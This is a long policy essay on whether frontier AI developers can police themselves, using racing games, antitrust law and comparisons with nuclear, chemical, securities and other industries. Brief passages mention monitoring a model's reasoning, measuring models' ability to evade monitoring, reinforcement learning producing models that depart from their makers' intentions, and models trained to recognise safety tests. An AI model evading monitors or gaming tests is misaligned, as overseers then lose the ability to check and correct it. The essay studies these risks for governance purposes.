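The people who build a model know it better than anyone else. They have the records of its training and its failed tests, and they can see what customers ask it to do. They can also change their rules quickly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July 2026. Seven weeks later, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, reported that OpenAI was monitoring everything its new Astra model did, including its written reasoning, and was testing whether the model pursued the aims its makers intended before letting more staff use it. A legislature would have struggled to hold even a first hearing in that time. If the new rules work badly, OpenAI can rewrite them the next day, but a flawed law may stay in force for decades.

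Companies also have a lot to lose. Victims can sue them, as people are already suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. A bank that no longer trusts its AI supplier can move to a competitor. If insurers decide that a disaster's losses are too large or unpredictable to cover, the company has to bear them itself. A developer whose value depends on profits it hopes to earn for decades has more reason than most to avoid a catastrophe this year. Its staff may also press for restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading developers, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development.

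The threat of a stricter law may give companies as much reason to restrain themselves as any of this. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves so that the public won't campaign for a law. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public, but campaigners would have to spend 4 to get it passed, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies offer voluntary measures worth slightly more than 6, the public does better by accepting them than by campaigning, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that the threat can work. Even companies that don't care about the public interest have reason to respond to it, provided they believe the law might pass.

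### Why caution may not pay

The main weakness in this case is that most of the harm from misuse falls on other people. Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of helping someone cause $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $500 million of expected damage a year, more than twice its cost. But if courts would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the damage, the safeguard would save the company just $50 million a year, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

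Even a tenth may be too high. The criminal is the obvious person to blame, but he usually can't pay. If a cyberattack causes a run on banks that weren't attacked themselves, those banks' depositors would struggle to prove in court that an AI developer caused their losses. So a developer is least likely to pay for the kind of harm that destabilises an economy. Its shareholders can also lose no more than they invested, however large the damage.

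Sharing a reputation weakens the incentive further. If a scandal at one developer costs five companies a total of 10 in lost business, split equally, the careless company bears only 2. In years without a scandal, it benefits from the reputation the other four have earned, because customers can't easily tell which developer's safeguards work. This is the free-rider problem, and it gets worse as more companies join a scheme.

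Fear of a law can also lead companies to make laws harder to pass. In the example from Maxwell and colleagues' model, if lobbying raises the campaigners' cost from 4 to 8, voluntary measures worth just over 2 are enough to deter them. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who welcomed some of OpenAI's policy ideas in April but pointed to its executives' role in Leading the Future, a political fund that lobbies for policies the AI industry favours. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in September that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements. A company may sincerely want some laws and still pay to defeat those it finds unacceptable.

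Lehane also conceded much of the critics' case. He wrote that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks and that AI's growing role in AI research demanded more than voluntary commitments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The signers of the employees' July statement, who included Pachocki, Amodei and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained why labs don't slow down despite such concerns. They wrote that every company and every country was under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

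### A game with two companies

A simple game shows how this pressure works. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for the companies.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 6 each | Company gets 1, rival gets 8 |
| **Company is fast** | Company gets 8, rival gets 1 | 3 each |

If the rival is careful, a company gets 8 by being fast and 6 by being careful. If the rival is fast, it gets 3 by being fast and only 1 by being careful. Speed is better in both cases, so in a single round both companies choose it and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both were careful. This happens even if neither company is greedy or mistaken. Promising to be careful doesn't help, since each company does better by breaking its promise.

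Real companies meet again with every new generation of models, so each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose both stay careful until one cheats, after which they race for good. The cheat gains 2 in the round when it cheats (8 instead of 6) and loses 3 in every later round (3 instead of 6). Let d be how much a company values the next round compared with this one. The later losses are then worth 3d/(1 − d) today, and care lasts if

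3d/(1 − d) ≥ 2, which means d ≥ 0.4.

A company that values the next round at 40% or more of the current one therefore has reason to stay careful. Few businesses discount next year's profits by more than half, but d also depends on whether there will be a next round. Suppose a company values future profits at 90% of present ones, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the next generation of models will settle the race permanently. Then d is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36, and the company does better by cheating. So cooperation is most fragile when companies think they are close to a decisive breakthrough, such as AI that can build its own successors, and many of them say they are approaching one.

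The calculation also assumes that a company always finds out when its rival cheats. If it finds out only some of the time, the rival is sure to gain 2 by cheating but may avoid the later losses. With d at 0.6, those losses are worth 4.5, so to deter cheating, the chance of detection in each round must be more than 2/4.5, or about 44%.

| Value of the next round compared with this one | Chance of detection needed to keep both companies careful |
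|---|---|
| 40% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% |

Patient companies can therefore sustain restraint with fairly poor monitoring, but impatient ones need to see nearly everything their competitors do. In practice, companies see rather little of each other's work, and a developer can train a model for months before a competitor learns that it exists. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world can't currently see what happens inside AI companies.

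If a company that chooses speed expects to pay a penalty of more than 2, it gets less than 6 against a careful rival and less than 1 against a fast one. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies need neither patience nor trust. The expected penalty is its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so the penalty must exceed 4 if inspectors catch half of all breaches and 20 if they catch one in ten. At the lower rate, a fine that a company could pay out of a day's revenue would not deter it.

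A government could impose the penalty, but so could an industry body if its members gave it the power. Lost customers or a successful lawsuit would have the same effect. People who trust self-regulation are in effect arguing that the market's penalty for carelessness is already above 2, while their opponents think it is lower. This is a disagreement about facts, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. A developer whose chatbot leaks a bank's files will probably lose the bank as a customer, but it is much less clear who would stop buying from a developer whose model helped a stranger write propaganda in another country.

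### What the game leaves out

The numbers in the table measure only what the companies get, not the effects on the public. They would be the same whether speed put a whole payment system at risk or merely gave customers better products sooner. If speed endangers the payment system, the penalty should be larger than one based only on the companies' interests. But if customers would just get better products sooner, two companies that agree to slow down in the name of caution are colluding.

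The game also wrongly assumes that care and speed always conflict. Businesses prefer models that do what they are told, so a developer that works out how to make a model reliable may sell more of it, and it faces no dilemma about that kind of safety work. The game also leaves out honest mistakes. If a company wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated, the threat to race permanently ends an agreement that was working, so a real scheme would need milder punishments and a way to settle disputes.

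Adding more companies tends to make things worse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A number e between 0 and 1 measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins safely, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses

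s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2. If the five hated losing to each other only half as much, they would choose 0.4, so reducing hostility between teams can improve safety as much as removing competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can rise when teams know more about each other's abilities, because teams that learn they are evenly matched have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety. This raises a concern about having companies monitor an agreement by publishing how good their AI models are. But the teams in the paper's model cannot make agreements, so the result shows the danger of sharing information about capability only when there is no agreement for it to support.

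Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), because they thought companies could change the payoffs. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other to do so, gain a lot from mutual care, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by cheating, and would all be harmed by a race. Each of these conditions except trust corresponds to a number in the table, and small changes can matter a great deal. If the payoff for being fast while the rival is careful falls from 8 to 7, a company needs to value the next round only 25% as much as this one, rather than 40%. Joint safety research might lower this payoff, since a company that cheats would lose access to it. Opening more of the work to outside oversight might also lower it, and would raise the chance of detection.

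### The proposal for agreed limits

OpenAI proposed an agreement of roughly this kind on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman were mainly worried about people losing control of AI, not about misuse, but a limit on what the newest models can do would also limit what a criminal could do with them.

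They wanted shared rules so that cautious developers would not fall behind, which is the problem in the game. They said OpenAI had already paused some of its work in September "at a real competitive cost". But they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without checks and penalties, the proposal depends on companies valuing future cooperation highly and catching each other often enough by other means.

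Whether companies could catch each other depends on what they measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, the score falls to 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well.

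In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, one of which is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

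OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan on this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop slightly past GPT-4's score, they could have kept the agreement and still made most of the progress of those years. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, had already described a similar problem with rules based on computing power. It notes that pretraining accounted for 90–99% of the computing used in training when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that later methods have made pretraining compute a steadily worse guide to ability.

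Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable, and it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flaws in some contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also reports Anthropic's worry that developers might spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Capability could then jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

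In the game's terms, a limit on loss alone would let a company be fast while appearing careful. The chance of detecting a breach might be close to 100%, but what matters is the chance of detecting dangerous progress, which would be much lower. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These are better measures of danger, but they are harder to compare between companies and leave more room to dispute whether a company has crossed a line. Pachocki had also suggested using loss together with other measurements, so his position is closer to Kaplan's than the words "proposal" and "reply" imply.

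Their exchange was also a small example of cooperation. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Kaplan responded within weeks by publishing Anthropic's scores. This built some trust and required a moderate sacrifice. But publishing scores was far easier than stopping a valuable model, and neither company has yet accepted a specific limit.

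### Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

Even if companies wanted a binding agreement, competition law might forbid it. US antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a customer may see slower AI development as a restriction of output. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down, which they say would make subscriptions worth less, but not to any company slowing down on its own.

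The plaintiffs and the companies are describing the same game. The two companies get 12 in total if both take care and 6 if they race, but the table doesn't show whether the extra 6 comes from avoiding disasters or from spending less on improving products. Altman and Brockman themselves argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement is easier to defend if it ends when companies meet stated safety conditions, because a cartel has no reason to include such a clause. OpenAI's proposal has such a clause in outline. Kaplan also describes the proposal as something each developer could adopt individually, which is probably legally safer than a joint contract but easier to abandon.

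Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. Companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. It might be one, but an honest company would also have reason to ask, since being careful puts it at a disadvantage unless its rivals are careful too.

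Most antitrust specialists think an exemption is unnecessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of a politically varied panel of experts opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

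These experts are probably right about companies sharing test methods or warning each other of attacks. An agreement to delay products is a harder case. The panel's favourite remedy was a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. But such a letter doesn't stop customers from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit. A law requiring every developer to meet the same standard would avoid the problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of agreeing with each other.

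### Competitors who never sign

An agreement among American companies does not bind developers elsewhere. If outsiders catch up while the members are being careful, the members gain less from mutual care. Suppose each gets 5 from it instead of 6, with the other payoffs unchanged. To stay careful, the companies must then value the next round at least 60% as much as this one. If each gets 4, they must value it at least 80% as much. If each gets 3, they do no better than in a race, and the agreement fails however patient they are. This overstates the problem somewhat, since a foreign competitor would also take business from a company that cheated.

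The size of the lead therefore matters. A group of companies with a one-year lead can spend three months on safety and stay ahead, but a group with a three-month lead can't. Companies may be able to keep their lead through a short delay but not a long one, which favours limits tied to specific safeguards over an open-ended slowdown. The risk of losing the lead also explains why developers want governments involved. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards, and Lehane wrote that international standards would be necessary. But governments face the same dilemma, and they can't sue each other for cheating as easily as companies can.

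Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw them or watch who uses them, so victims may find it harder to hold anyone responsible. Lehane argued that rules for frontier AI shouldn't become a way of restricting open models, most of which compete on cost and control rather than on being the most capable. That describes the market fairly, but for misuse, a model's rank matters less than what it can do. A model that can break into a bank is dangerous even if a better one exists, and Lehane himself expects open models to approach today's frontier.

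When a hacker can use a capable open model, a company that refuses to help him prevents only the harm he couldn't do with that model. The company then has less reason to refuse, since it loses a customer and may suspect that the attack will happen anyway. Refusing still helps, because keeping the newest models from attackers preserves the defenders' head start, which Brockman calls a "defenders window".

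## Comparing AI with industries that have policed themselves

If the argument about incentives is right, companies follow shared rules only when someone can catch them cheating and they would lose more by cheating than they would gain. Several industries have tried to create these conditions, with very different results. The aircraft industry only partly policed itself, because the state wrote the rules and the manufacturers did much of the checking.

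| Industry and scheme | Who wrote the rules | Who inspected | What violators faced | Government threat | What people measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals: Responsible Care (1989) | A trade association | The companies themselves, until outside certification in the 2000s | Expulsion in theory | Stricter pollution laws | Toxic emissions |
| Nuclear power: Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO (1979) | The institute | Its staff and engineers from other utilities | Shame before their peers, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | An agency that can close plants | Emergency shutdowns, radiation, plant grades |
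| Securities: Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA (2007), and its predecessor (1939) | A private body, with federal approval | The body's examiners | Fines, suspension, a ban from the business | An agency that can overrule the body | Complaints and disciplinary records |
| Video games: age ratings (1994) | An industry ratings board | Industry and federal undercover shoppers | Fines, loss of space in shops | Laws against selling violent games to children | Sales to children |
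| Aircraft: delegated certification | A federal agency | Mostly the manufacturer's own engineers | Refusal of approval, grounding | The same agency | Accidents |
| Social media: EU disinformation code (2018) | The platforms, at the EU's urging | The platforms | Almost nothing | A future law | Mostly the platforms' own activity |

### Chemical companies that graded themselves

The chemical industry created Responsible Care after the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main US trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. It required them to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less office paper. One of the association's board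 members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that US law requires. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. Responsible Care had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. These firms were dirtier than comparable non-members, and they improved more slowly.

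This doesn't prove that the scheme made its members worse. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although that test relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did. The safest conclusion is that joining did not speed up improvement. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in those years, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that had little to do with the scheme.

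Firms choose whether to join a self-regulation program, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, predicted a plant's membership from facts about its owner's other plants, such as how far federal rules already forced them to cut pollution. They found no sign that membership reduced pollution for a given size of plant, and some signs that membership increased it. Their estimates of the increase went from 7–9% in a draft to about 15% in the 2013 published version, so its size is uncertain.

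In 2002, the industry replied to King and Lenox that it had modernised the codes and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member had to be certified by a third party. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which covered 821 plants, found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents. This may be because the certifiers examined companies' management systems more than their results.

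According to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, an accident at one chemical company used to pull down the share prices of others, but this happened much less after Responsible Care began. The scheme seems to have reassured investors without making its members cleaner. Anyone who treats membership of an AI safety scheme as proof of safety could make the same mistake.

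### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December US utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which investigated the worst oil spill in US waters, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that about 20 inspectors visited each site every two years, spent two weeks there and several more weeks on analysis, and graded the site from 1 to 5. About a third of the inspectors were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from the industry but did not inspect their own companies.

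Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggers a shutdown. The industry's mutual insurer charges well-graded sites less, and its board would quickly consider dropping any utility that left INPO. Executives pay attention as a result. The chairman of one large power company told Claims Journal (2010) that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear units but was less sure about his coal-fired ones.

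In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees explained that competent nuclear utilities cared so much about incompetent ones because, after Three Mile Island, they saw that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations turned this fear into what Rees called an industrial morality, a shared idea of what a responsible operator does, which managers enforced on each other. Congress had already made operators share some of the financial risk. Reddy, writing about insurance for AI, notes that the Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if a major accident at any plant exhausts the private insurance.

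Rees also thought INPO needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO understood the danger before the NRC did, but more than two years of peer pressure did not fix it. INPO began reporting serious problems there in December 1984, and in January 1986 its president told the owner's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low". According to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, the NRC still described the operators as well qualified that June. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant, where operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reform, and the company's president and chairman both left within months.

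INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure, because every nuclear utility joined and left no outsiders for comparison. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, but the government also tightened its rules after 1979. INPO keeps its grades secret. The industry also funds INPO, which the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised as a conflict of interest. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the NRC had given in to the industry and left it to regulate itself. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time. Still, US plants have not had another meltdown, and the commission's judgement that INPO helped is reasonable.

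### Stockbrokers and video games

Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulating associations in 1938, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA. A broker that deals with the public must normally belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments and can investigate brokers itself.

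The SEC has also had to discipline the private regulator. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that, for many stocks, dealers on Nasdaq, a market the NASD owned, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its market, and the NASD separated its regulatory work from the running of Nasdaq. FINRA's record remains mixed. In a 2019 study, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that many who lost their jobs over it soon found others in the industry. Nobody knows what the figure would be without FINRA, but the study relied on public records that the system produces. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a similar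 body for AI.

The video game industry produced the clearest improvement. It founded its ratings board in 1994, after US senators threatened to legislate on violent games. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops to try to buy games rated M, for players 17 and over. Shops refused only 16% of them in 2000, according to Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. The share who could buy a game fell to 69% in 2003 and 42% in 2005. Los Angeles Times' *Survey* reported that many legislators wanted to ban such sales in 2005. By 2008, the share had fallen to 20%. According to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009), most of the big retailers by then belonged to a council that sent in its own undercover shoppers twice a year.

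In June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent games to children, which removed most of the legal threat. Yet the FTC found in 2012 that 13% of children could buy an M-rated game, the same share as in 2010, so stores kept complying for at least a year after the ruling. However, turning a child away cost a shop only one sale, and the FTC named the chains that broke the rule. In the same survey, children could buy restricted music CDs 47% of the time, so the FTC's checks alone do not explain the games industry's result.

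### Aircraft and social media

The Deepwater Horizon commission also praised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting aircraft makers' own engineers approve technical data on its behalf. It mentioned Boeing and called the arrangement "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". Flying had become far safer over the decades, and the agency could not hire enough specialists to check every part.

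About eight years after that praise, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some of its employees misled the FAA about it. Boeing was also hurrying to match a new Airbus model. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing engineers who did approval work for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The company had strong long-term reasons to avoid a crash, and its engineers knew the aircraft better than any official could. But the people who checked the work depended on Boeing for their careers, and the regulator could no longer notice what they left out.

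The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation had much weaker checks. Facebook, Google, Twitter and other companies signed it in 2018, promising to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. Each company reported on itself in its own way. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it criticized the inconsistent definitions, missing data and lack of common measures. The platforms could report how many accounts they had removed, but not whether users saw less disinformation.

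A stronger version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories and more detailed reporting. Twitter withdrew in May 2023, and the code included no way to prevent or penalize this. But Twitter could not withdraw from the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposed binding duties on the largest platforms from that August. In 2025 the Commission made the code part of the system for judging whether platforms comply with the act.

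### What separates success from failure

Self-regulation seems to work best when an industry has few companies, an accident at one threatens them all, inspectors can find what companies want to hide, expulsion harms a company, and a credible regulator backs the scheme. INPO met all five conditions. FINRA has thousands of member firms but compensates with compulsory membership and a strong federal agency. The games industry had only a few large retailers to watch, and those checking on them published what they found. Responsible Care and the EU code both lacked real inspection and punishment. The 737 MAX shows that the other four conditions may not be enough if inspection fails.

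The Deepwater Horizon commission's findings suggest that an industry's safety body should not also lobby for it. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for oil companies while fighting regulation on their behalf, and one industry representative said the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), says INPO works partly because it focuses only on nuclear safety. The chemical industry's trade association ran the industry's safety program, Responsible Care, while also lobbying.

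These lessons need some caution because the cases are not a random sample. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observed that these codes arise in industries the public already distrusts or considers unsafe. Self-regulation might do better in industries with fewer problems. Researchers can measure a scheme's effect most easily when many firms stay out of it, so the best evidence may come from the weaker schemes. Six cases are also too few to establish which of five conditions matters most, particularly when the conditions came from some of the same cases. *A Public Role for the Private Sector*, a Brookings book, lists similar conditions, including a high risk of government regulation, low competition and a valuable reputation, but it uses them to predict when industries will adopt their own rules, not whether the rules will work.

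### Whether AI meets the conditions

Few companies develop frontier AI. Six signed the White House Accord, whereas INPO had 26 member utilities in 2010. But US utilities mostly had their own territories, so one could lend its best engineers to another without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and few would welcome a rival's engineers into their training systems. RAND, a US research organisation, cites competitive pressure as a reason to doubt that self-regulation will make AI developers secure enough, though it warns that heavy-handed rules have drawbacks too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining even INPO. An AI scheme would also have to cope with foreign developers and makers of open-weight models who never sign.

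People disagree about whether AI companies would all suffer for one company's failure. A catastrophe that the public blamed on AI could bring harsh laws for every developer, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. After a smaller scandal, though, customers might move to a competitor, and no law makes AI developers pay for each other's disasters. Misuse is also harder to trace than a reactor accident, because the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If the model came from a company outside a self-regulation scheme, the scheme's members could suffer for an attack that none of their inspections could have prevented.

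AI falls short on inspection, although this is changing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (April 2026) stated that only self-reporting, without outside verification, held the leading laboratories to their voluntary commitments. The accord has since provided for outside auditors. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that some ways of certifying how companies run their models cannot work under pure self-regulation, because a certificate needs a trusted third party to give it meaning. It accepts that an industry could set up accredited laboratories for this, but does not count that as pure self-regulation.

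Auditors also need something worth measuring. A chemical plant's emissions and a shop's sales to children are fairly easy to count, but there is no agreed count of the harm that a model has helped people do. Testers could make a useful start with the FTC's method by posing as criminals, asking each company's public models for help, and publishing how often they get it. That would put pressure on careless companies without revealing trade secrets. But it would miss stolen models and open ones that users have altered, and companies might train their models to recognise the test.

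Being expelled from an AI industry body would currently do a developer little harm. A developer can sell its products without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, whereas a broker outside FINRA can't normally deal with the public, and a nuclear utility outside INPO would risk its insurance. Insurers, cloud companies or government buyers could make membership more valuable by refusing to deal with developers that fail inspections, but they would then have to decide what to do when the best model comes from a developer that has failed.

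The greatest disagreement is over the role of a government regulator. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* points to aviation and nuclear power, where industry consortia helped improve safety, and suggests that similar bodies could use AI companies' expertise without burdening them excessively. But both industries also had a strong federal agency. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls nuclear power an unusually effective case of self-regulation while stressing the government's part in it. Congress has given no agency a comparable duty to inspect AI developers and stop unsafe operations. Supporters of voluntary rules can answer that the mere prospect of a law helped change how shops sold video games, but that rule was cheap to follow and anyone could check the results. Preventing AI misuse costs much more and is much harder to measure. The closer comparison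 is therefore the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where good private inspectors needed a regulator with the power to close the plant.

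## Reading what a company has promised

An inspector can check a company only against what it has promised, and AI companies' promises range from vague hopes to tasks with deadlines. To help tell them apart, a reader can ask what the company must do, what triggers that duty, by what date the company must act, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, what evidence the company must publish, and who may change the promise.

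Promises that sound equally firm can differ greatly in how exact they are. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. A sentence in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much more exact. It begins "Within 30 days of determining that we have an internally deployed model" and covers models used by staff inside the company that could pose significantly more risk than its public ones.

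| Test | The 2023 sentence on security | Anthropic's sentence of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required action | Spend something on security | Publish how the model changes the latest risk assessment |
| Trigger | None | Anthropic determines that it is using such a model |
| Deadline | None | 30 days |
| Who decides | Each company | Anthropic |
| Published evidence | None specified | The discussion itself |
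| Who may change it | Nobody named, but any company can stop | Anthropic's board, after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission |

A company could hardly break the 2023 promise, since any spending on security would keep it. An outsider could prove that Anthropic had broken its own promise if they knew when the 30 days began. But the 30 days begin only when Anthropic reaches its own conclusion about the model, so a slow decision postpones the deadline. Anthropic can also rewrite the promise, and Anthropic (2026) recorded in its change log that it had revised its approach to these updates by May.

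A company may make a vague promise in good faith. Anthropic used to list the exact controls it would need for future models, but came to think such lists were too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. A company that doesn't yet know which safeguard will work can honestly promise only a result or a process, but it can still say who will judge the result and when.

### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

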